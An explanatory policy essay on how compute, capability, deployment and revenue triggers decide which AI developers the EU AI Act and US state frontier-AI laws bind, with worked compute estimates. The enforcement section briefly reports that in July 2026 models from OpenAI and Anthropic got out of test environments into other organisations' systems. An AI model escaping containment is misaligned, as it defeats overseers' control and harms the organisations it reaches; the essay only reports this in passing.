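# How the triggers in AI pause and licensing rules decide which developers are bound

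## What a trigger is, and which developers there are to bind

Since 2023, governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some make developers publish safety plans or report accidents. Others, many of them still proposals, would require a licence or an outside audit before a developer trains or sells a model, or would halt the work altogether. Hardly any are meant to cover everyone who works with AI. Lawmakers are concerned with dangers such as help with biological weapons or systems that evade human control, and these don't come from a hospital that buys scheduling software or a student who trains a small network on a laptop. Each rule therefore needs a trigger, which is a test that decides whether a given developer or model falls under it.

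*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why a law would work badly if it used the term "frontier model", a common name for the most advanced systems, without defining it. Nobody can tell from the phrase alone which models it covers, so cautious companies would spend money on duties they do not owe while others broke the law without knowing it. The usual remedy is a numerical threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in other fields of law. In the United States, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law,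 and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve.

### Four kinds of trigger

A compute threshold is based on how much calculation went into training a model. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report on any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

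A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. The same order also had one, written as a description of models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A lawmaker can instead tie the trigger to a measured result, much as US product-safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million and relies on laboratory tests to measure it.

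A deployment trigger takes effect when a developer releases a model, sells it or offers it as a service. If a rule requires a safety report before any public release, for example, a company that keeps a model for its own engineers does not have to file one, however capable the model is.

The last kind is a size test, which depends on a company's revenue, spending or number of users. The $500,000 threshold in labour law is one example. Another is the user threshold in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

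These triggers can be checked at different times, which limits what each can regulate. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips, but it can measure capabilities only after training has produced a model. A deployment trigger applies on a date the developer picks, and a revenue figure is final only when the accounting period closes. A rule that relies on test results alone can therefore hardly govern training, though it could still govern release.

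Triggers also differ in who can check whether a developer meets them. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, points out that a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without learning anything about the customer's model. A capability test often needs access to the model itself. A trigger is weak if only the developer can check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that left companies to decide whether it applied to them, and warn that such a policy can fail because so few companies respond.

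### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Slower chips take longer to reach the same total.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. The formula has a 6 because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a "sparse" model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, the formula includes only the active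 ones.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that US laws use. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its parameter count and dataset size. The developer in the example would have to cut its training data to about 4 trillion tokens to get under the EU threshold, and would need about 42 trillion to pass the US one.

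The formula also gives a rough cost. Heim assumed that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $1.80 an hour. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for a large run, 10^25 FLOP costs about $12 million and 10^26 about $125 million. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

A model's compute total depends on which activities are counted. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, general dataset. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the same institute, notes that the EU AI Act adds up the compute for all activities meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) and generating artificial training data. Two laws with the same compute threshold can therefore cover different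 models if they count different activities.

Outsiders also have trouble estimating compute because many developers no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an outside estimate is 6 × 10^25, the true figure could therefore be on either side of the US threshold. Regulators will need records from the developer or the cloud provider to enforce a compute threshold.

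### AND, OR and the developers in between

Many rules combine two or more tests, and whether "and" or "or" joins them can matter as much as the numbers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used "or" in one version and "and" in another. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, *or* if its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, the second test would have extended the bill to strong models that needed less compute.

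Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the final version dropped that branch. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train at market prices. At first the cost condition made no difference, because nobody could buy that much computing for less, but computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, the $125 million run in the estimate above would cost about $62 million, and a model with the same compute and abilities would no longer have been covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that a state agency could have updated the compute figure, but changing the cost figure would have required a new statute.

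The general point is simple. An extra test joined by AND can never bring a developer in, and one joined by OR can never let a developer out. A rule that requires compute AND revenue therefore covers fewer developers than one that requires compute AND (revenue OR spending). The difference between the two consists of developers that use a great deal of compute and spend heavily but sell little. Four imaginary developers show the effect:

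| Developer | Over the compute line? | Over the revenue line? | Over the AI spending line? | Compute AND revenue | Compute AND (revenue OR spending) | Compute OR revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | yes | yes | yes | covered | covered | covered |
| Well-funded lab with no sales | yes | no | yes | exempt | covered | covered |
| Retail chain trying out a small model | no | yes | no | exempt | exempt | covered |
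| Low-cost lab with a very capable model | no | no | no | exempt | exempt | exempt |

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers developers who do not pose the risk it is aimed at, as "compute OR revenue" does with the retail chain. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses developers who do pose that risk. "Compute AND revenue" misses the lab with no sales. Only a capability trigger would cover the low-cost lab, since no combination of these three tests does.

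Some error is unavoidable because most triggers measure a proxy. Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so a trigger can stop serving its purpose if either relationship changes. US export controls on supercomputers had this problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by its processing speed, but ordinary commercial machines soon caught up, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising the figure to avoid harming American computer makers. A fixed compute threshold can miss strong models as algorithms improve. It can also cover more and more models as budgets grow, and Epoch AI warns that regulators must then either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

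Company size is an even looser stand-in. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic size tests such as headcount, partly because small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has. A size test may also cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. Adding a compute threshold would exclude most of those firms, but it would make the gap for small developers worse, because a developer would have to meet both tests to be bound.

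### Six kinds of developer

Google and Meta are diversified companies that each earn well over $100 billion a year, mostly from advertising. Any revenue test that looks at the whole company will cover them, and would do so even if they had never trained a model. The size of their AI divisions is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used computing power equal to about 1.58 million H100 chips, and Meta's Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. A test that counted only AI spending would raise the same problem of how to divide the company's accounts.

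**Labs with high revenue.** OpenAI was probably the largest user of compute at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and Anthropic had about 1.19 million. These figures cover whole fleets, much of which serve customers, so they don't measure training compute. Still, companies on this scale could easily reach the thresholds. At the working speed assumed above, OpenAI's entire fleet would perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours.

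OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The Chinese financial site 金融界, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a $10.9 billion operating loss for the same quarter in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Together, these figures imply operating costs of about $21 billion for the quarter. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 commitment for computing alone at roughly $50 billion, about triple the year before.

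Anthropic's figures come mostly from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports $8.9 billion in such expense against that revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter alone.

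Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. According to 金融界, Anthropic includes cloud companies' sales of its models, while OpenAI includes only its own share in some of its partnerships. Both companies are so large that the difference doesn't affect whether a revenue test covers them. But the choice of method could determine whether a company near the threshold is covered, and a statute that doesn't define "revenue" leaves that choice open.

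**Some well-funded labs have little or no revenue**, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2024. According to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion in July 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia had just made an investment that SSI said would multiply its compute by ten within 12 months. Neither company disclosed the sum, but press reports put it at $5 billion, on top of $7 billion that SSI had already raised, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

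SSI's announcement gave a multiple but no starting figure, so it does not show which compute thresholds the company has passed or will pass. Nor does the money SSI has raised show how much it has spent. Still, a lab with funds on this scale can afford many runs at 10^26 operations. If it does one before it sells anything, a revenue test will exempt it, but a spending test probably will not. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close. A launch would set off a deployment trigger at once, while revenue would take longer to build up.

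**Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known developers of such models are Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, about twice the EU line and a fifth of the US one, and 1.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, a tenth of the EU line. Both estimates are for older models, from a dataset that runs to about mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of what either company trains now. They still show that well-known developers have trained models between the two lines and below both. By March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues had listed a later DeepSeek model, R1, among the most capable in the world.

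Size tests also fit these companies poorly because others can run an open-weight model on their own machines without paying or notifying its developer. Neither revenue nor a count of registered users therefore measures how far the model has spread.

A **start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model** might download an open-weight model and train it further on legal documents. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model from the example on 1 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training. If a law counts only the start-up's own training, the start-up falls far below any threshold. If the law attributes the original training to whoever modifies the model, a firm with a handful of employees becomes responsible for 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 tried to settle this with a separate threshold that few start-ups would come near. Fine-tuning created a new covered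 model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

**University groups** fall outside a compute threshold almost automatically, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts this among the main advantages of such thresholds. A single training run at the EU threshold costs about $12 million at the prices above, and few academic groups can spend that on one model. A capability trigger could still bind them, because a biology department could train a small, specialised model with a dangerous skill on a modest budget. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Revenue tests normally leave universities out, unless the drafter counts tuition fees and hospital income as revenue.

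### What the trigger sets off

How much an error matters depends on what the developer must then do. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident is a light duty, so if a badly drawn trigger imposes it on the fine-tuning start-up, the firm loses some staff time and perhaps pays a lawyer. If the duty is to obtain a licence before training, the same mistake can delay the start-up by months, which a firm with a year's money in the bank may not survive, and a stop order or a ban ends the project.

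Missing a developer also does more harm as duties grow. If a publishing rule doesn't cover a lab like SSI, the public goes without one company's documents. A lab that a pause doesn't cover can continue the work the pause was meant to stop while its competitors can't, which gives investors and researchers a reason to move there. Such a gap could defeat the pause, so under-inclusion is a worse error for a pause than over-inclusion. It is less clear which error is worse for a licensing rule.

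Heavy duties also give companies more reason to stay under the threshold. Few would shrink a training run to avoid writing a report, but many might do so to avoid needing a licence. Heim argues that this is partly harmless when the threshold is based on compute, because a developer that trains with less compute usually ends up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. The argument does not apply to tests of company size, because a lab can stay under those by delaying sales or moving its research into a separate company with no income, without changing its model.

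The main defenders of compute thresholds recommend using them first to trigger light duties. Heim and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both treat the threshold as a filter. Models that exceed it are subject to reporting and testing, and the results determine whether stricter duties follow. Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute as a measure but accept it on much the same terms. This approach works well for rules about release, because the finished model can be tested. But a licence to train or a ban on training has to apply before the model exists, so it cannot depend on the results of testing that model.

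## The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25 operations that a developer can contest

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. A company that offers any such model in the EU has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is among the most advanced, the company must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act's name for this upper tier is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

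The legal trigger for the upper tier is a model's capability, although people usually describe it as a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator assumes that a model above that threshold is capable enough to qualify until the developer proves otherwise.

Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The guidelines are not binding, because the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

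### Which models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. A developer can't easily check that, so the guidelines add a figure. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. That much compute typically trains a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, and costs about $125,000 at the prices in the previous section.

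The 10^23 figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 falls inside if it is broadly capable. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. Some of its original examples had used less than 10^23, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent what the Act was meant to cover.

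The Act also has a deployment trigger. The duties fall on a "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model as a download, through an API, or in a chatbot or phone app counts, even if it is free. The developer's location doesn't matter. A foreign developer that sells only to companies abroad can still become a provider if one of those companies builds the model into a product for the EU market. The developer can avoid this only by clearly ruling out use in the EU in advance, in which case the duties pass to the company that brought the model into the EU.

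### The presumption of systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that compute serves as a proxy because the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, and compute was one of the better approximations available when the Act was written.

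"Most advanced" is a relative standard, and the Commission reads it that way. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations until someone changes it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, said the models in the upper tier came from "a handful of companies". As training budgets grow, models far less advanced than the best will also cross the threshold.

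The Commission can correct this without a new statute. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary, and to add benchmarks, through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The EU figure is therefore easier to change than the cost figure in California's SB 1047 would have been. But the European Commission's web page *Article 51*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

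### What goes into the total

The guidelines specify what compute the EU total includes beyond pre-training. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it starts from an existing model's parameters, it counts the compute that produced them. It doesn't count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or research that only added to the staff's knowledge.

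The exclusion that matters most concerns distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them:

- Training the large model: 3.6 × 10^25, not counted
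- Writing the text, at two operations per parameter per token: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23
- Training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23

The counted total is 9.8 × 10^23 operations, about a tenth of the threshold, even though the small model may have gained much of the large one's ability. The guidelines partly address this by treating whatever a developer does after its main pre-training run as further work on the same model, so a company's own distilled versions may remain subject to the original's duties. This would not cover a version distilled by a competitor.

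Developers may also estimate their compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### How a developer notifies and contests

A developer has to estimate the compute before its main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the developer has two weeks under Article 52 to notify the Commission, and must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking compute, because later fine-tuning could push the total over the threshold. If a developer fails to give notice, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the company.

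The developer may send its objections with the notification. The European Commission's guidelines allow two arguments. The first is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the developer can support with benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts. The Commission compares these with the most advanced models at the time and considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The second argument is that the model has such capabilities but poses no systemic risk. This looks much harder to win, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of what the law requires.

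The burden of proof is on the developer. Its evidence has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, and the Act describes success as exceptional. Before refusing, the Commission sends a draft decision, and the developer can respond. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, sets no deadline for the decision. A developer that wins is free of the duties from the day it is told of the decision, but has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

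### Models below the line

The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the criteria in that annex of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use, and the number of registered end users.

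Under one criterion, the Commission is to presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This settles only one part of an overall assessment. To place the model in the upper tier, the Commission must still conclude that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models.

The low-cost lab with a very capable model escaped every combination of compute, revenue and spending tests in the previous section. Under the Act, only designation could impose the upper-tier duties on it. A Chinese open-weight model as strong as DeepSeek's R1 was in early 2025 would be an obvious candidate. Since registrations don't show how widely an open-weight model has spread, the Commission would have to rely on test results.

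A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, but only with new reasons. A developer whose model is above the threshold has to report itself and carries the burden of proof, while a model below the threshold enters the upper tier only if the Commission notices it and makes the case for including it.

### The one-third rule for modified models

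Most European companies that work with general-purpose models adapt one that somebody else trained. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is more than one third of the original training compute.

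If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the upper tier and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The table applies both versions of the threshold to the 400-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The costs use the same chip prices as before.

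| Original model | Original compute | One third of it | Fixed number if the original is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, upper tier | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 (about $15 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 (about $4 million) |
| 8 billion parameters, lower tier | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 (about $300,000) | 3.3 × 10^22 (about $42,000) |

The start-up in the previous section used 2.4 × 10^21 operations to fine-tune the larger model on 1 billion tokens of legal text. That is one five-thousandth of the compute that would make the start-up a provider, so it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to become one. The smaller model would also require 5 trillion tokens, because the compute for both the original training and the fine-tuning grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would not discourage work on small models.

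The fixed numbers are less fair, because when the original developer keeps its compute secret, the start-up's allowance shrinks to between a quarter and a seventh of what it would have been. Even the lower numbers are far above the compute used in ordinary fine-tuning, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that firms making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

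A start-up that passes the one-third mark when modifying a lower-tier model only has to document its own changes and data. If the original model is in the upper tier, the modified model is too, and the start-up must meet the full set of safety duties.

The rule leaves some gaps. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so apparently neither company has to notify the Commission. A more serious gap is that compute is a poor measure of a modification's effect on a model. A few million tokens of well-chosen virology data might change the risk more than a trillion tokens of news articles. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a company that made such a small but risky modification as a provider,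 but the company would have little warning.

### What open-weight developers are excused from

Developers of open-weight models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about that data.

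Many downloadable models don't qualify. The licence has to allow anyone to use, change and pass on the model, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies it, as does a clause requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users. The developer can sell optional support but can't make money from access. In the European Commission's reading, that excludes models that are free for academics but paid for businesses, and models available only on the developer's own website with advertising.

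The exemption for open developers does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act excuses open developers from paperwork on the theory that an open release already provides the transparency that the paperwork is for. The additional duties for systemic-risk models have other purposes, such as testing for dangerous abilities, and publishing a model's parameters does not replace that testing. Publication also makes the Commission's power to order a model withdrawn from the market much weaker, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

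The 10^25 line matters more to an open-weight developer than to a closed one, because crossing it adds the safety duties and also brings back the paperwork. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that Mistral made its newest model available for download in October 2026. Mistral's duties for that model depend on the licence and on a compute total that outsiders can only estimate.

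### Relief for small firms

The upper tier has no revenue, staff or spending test. A company with 20 employees that trains a model above 10^25 operations has the same basic duties as Google. The Act's preamble says that compliance should take account of a provider's size and that small firms should have simpler ways to comply, but this does not remove their duties.

The Act's lower cap on fines for small and medium-sized firms does not extend to providers of general-purpose models. Dataconomy reports that the maximum for smaller firms is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, but that rule is in the Act's general article on penalties. A separate article covers providers of general-purpose models, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that their ceiling is the *higher* of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a start-up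 with €2 million in sales, 3 percent is €60,000, but the ceiling is €15 million, more than seven years of revenue. The Commission is unlikely to fine it that much, because penalties must be proportionate. Still, the maximum fine is far larger relative to a small firm's size than to a big one's.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, changed little of this. It mainly affected "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring or credit. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules for these systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus also extended some of the relief for small firms, such as simpler documentation for high-risk systems, to companies that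 have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. This helps a firm that sells recruitment software, but it doesn't change the 10^25 threshold for a mid-sized developer of large models. The Commission's pages for Articles 51 and 52 mark passages that the Omnibus amended, and no passages are marked in either article.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The changes did not even delay the rules for general-purpose models.

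### Who has signed, and enforcement since August 2026

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up for the Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in 2025. Refusing doesn't change whether the Act covers a company, but Meta has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more questions. Developers below the upper tier may also sign, so a signature doesn't prove that a developer is in that tier.

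It is unclear which developers have notified the Commission or whether any has contested the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of upper-tier models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not have to publish the notifications, the objections or its answers, so the only public sign of a successful challenge might be a model's absence from the list.

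The Commission has had its full powers over model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with upper-tier models received additional questions about their safety duties. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. The Commission did not name them.

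These reports suggest that the lower tier now includes at least a few dozen companies that the AI Office thinks worth questioning. The number that received the extra questions is not public, but Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says that the office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their internal security. In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November about safety incidents.

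The office's reach depends heavily on what companies tell it. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post. The unit that uses the new powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or about one for each company that received a request. A staff this small can handle notifications as they arrive. Searching for unreported models, or for strong ones below the threshold, takes much more work, so designation is probably the weaker half of the system for now.

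### The complaint about mid-sized European developers

Critics of the 10^25 threshold object that it covers European companies far smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024, took about twice that much computation to train. At the prices used here, a run of that size costs about $26 million, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in under nine hours. Yet the Act gives the model's European developer the same duties as OpenAI, while the US laws with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover a model of that size.

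The usual reply is that developers can rebut the presumption, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* emphasizes. This argument has become stronger with time, because a developer that trained a model with the same compute today could show benchmark results well behind those of the leading models, and the law's definition of high-impact capabilities would support its case. If the results were not behind, the model would be about as capable as the leading ones, and its inclusion would be hard to call a mistake.

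But the burdens of rebuttal fall hardest on the companies it is supposed to help. A mid-sized developer has to pay for evaluations and lawyers, and it has to meet the upper-tier duties while it waits for the Commission's answer, which has no deadline. It also has to plan the training run before it knows the outcome. Since the Commission does not have to publish its decisions, other developers may learn nothing from a successful rebuttal. Raising the threshold would spare all such companies the procedure, but the Commission would then have to find any strong models between the old and new thresholds itself.

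### Which of the six kinds of developer are bound

| Developer | Lower-tier duties | Upper-tier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified companies (Google, Meta) | yes | yes, for models above 10^25 |
| Labs with high revenue (OpenAI, Anthropic) | yes | yes, for models above 10^25 |
| Well-funded lab with no product (SSI) | not before it offers a model in the EU | uncertain before release |
| Mid-sized or foreign open-weight developers (Mistral, DeepSeek) | yes, with less paperwork if the licence is fully open | above 10^25 unless a challenge succeeds; below it only if designated |
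| Start-up that fine-tunes | only if it uses more than a third of the original compute | the same, if the original model is in the upper tier |
| University groups | rarely | almost never |

SSI's lack of revenue does not matter here. It may fall outside the Act because it has released nothing, although the preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

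Universities could afford the 10^23 operations that mark a general-purpose model, but the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A group that publishes a model purely as research should therefore be outside it. A spin-off company would become a provider as soon as it offered the same model to customers.

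## California, New York and Illinois: 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in revenue

Congress has passed no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but three states have laws aimed at many of the same companies. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three now use the same two-step trigger. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The full set of duties applies only if the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under these definitions, a developer cannot avoid either threshold by showing that its model is weak, as it can try to do in the EU.

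### Where the 10^26 figure came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap in Executive Order 14110. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. The figure would apply only "until such technical conditions are defined" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

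President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). By then California's legislature had borrowed both figures for SB 1047, which combined the compute threshold with the $100 million cost floor described earlier (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, in AGORA, an online library of AI laws).

SB 1047 attached heavy duties to this trigger. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and testing, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the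 later bill, fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

The bill's fine-tuning clause decided who would be responsible for a modified model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model and passed both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below the compute threshold, the result would have counted as a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it didn't cause a catastrophe. At the chip prices used so far, reaching the compute threshold costs about $37 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference at first.

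However, the definition of a derivative also required more than $10 million of fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than that, which is the usual case, was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the bill elsewhere required developers to plan for such modifications, but it would have been important for a company that publishes open-weight models.

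### Newsom's objection to size as a trigger

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that cost and compute were the wrong criteria for deciding which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the covered ones, so a law about the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

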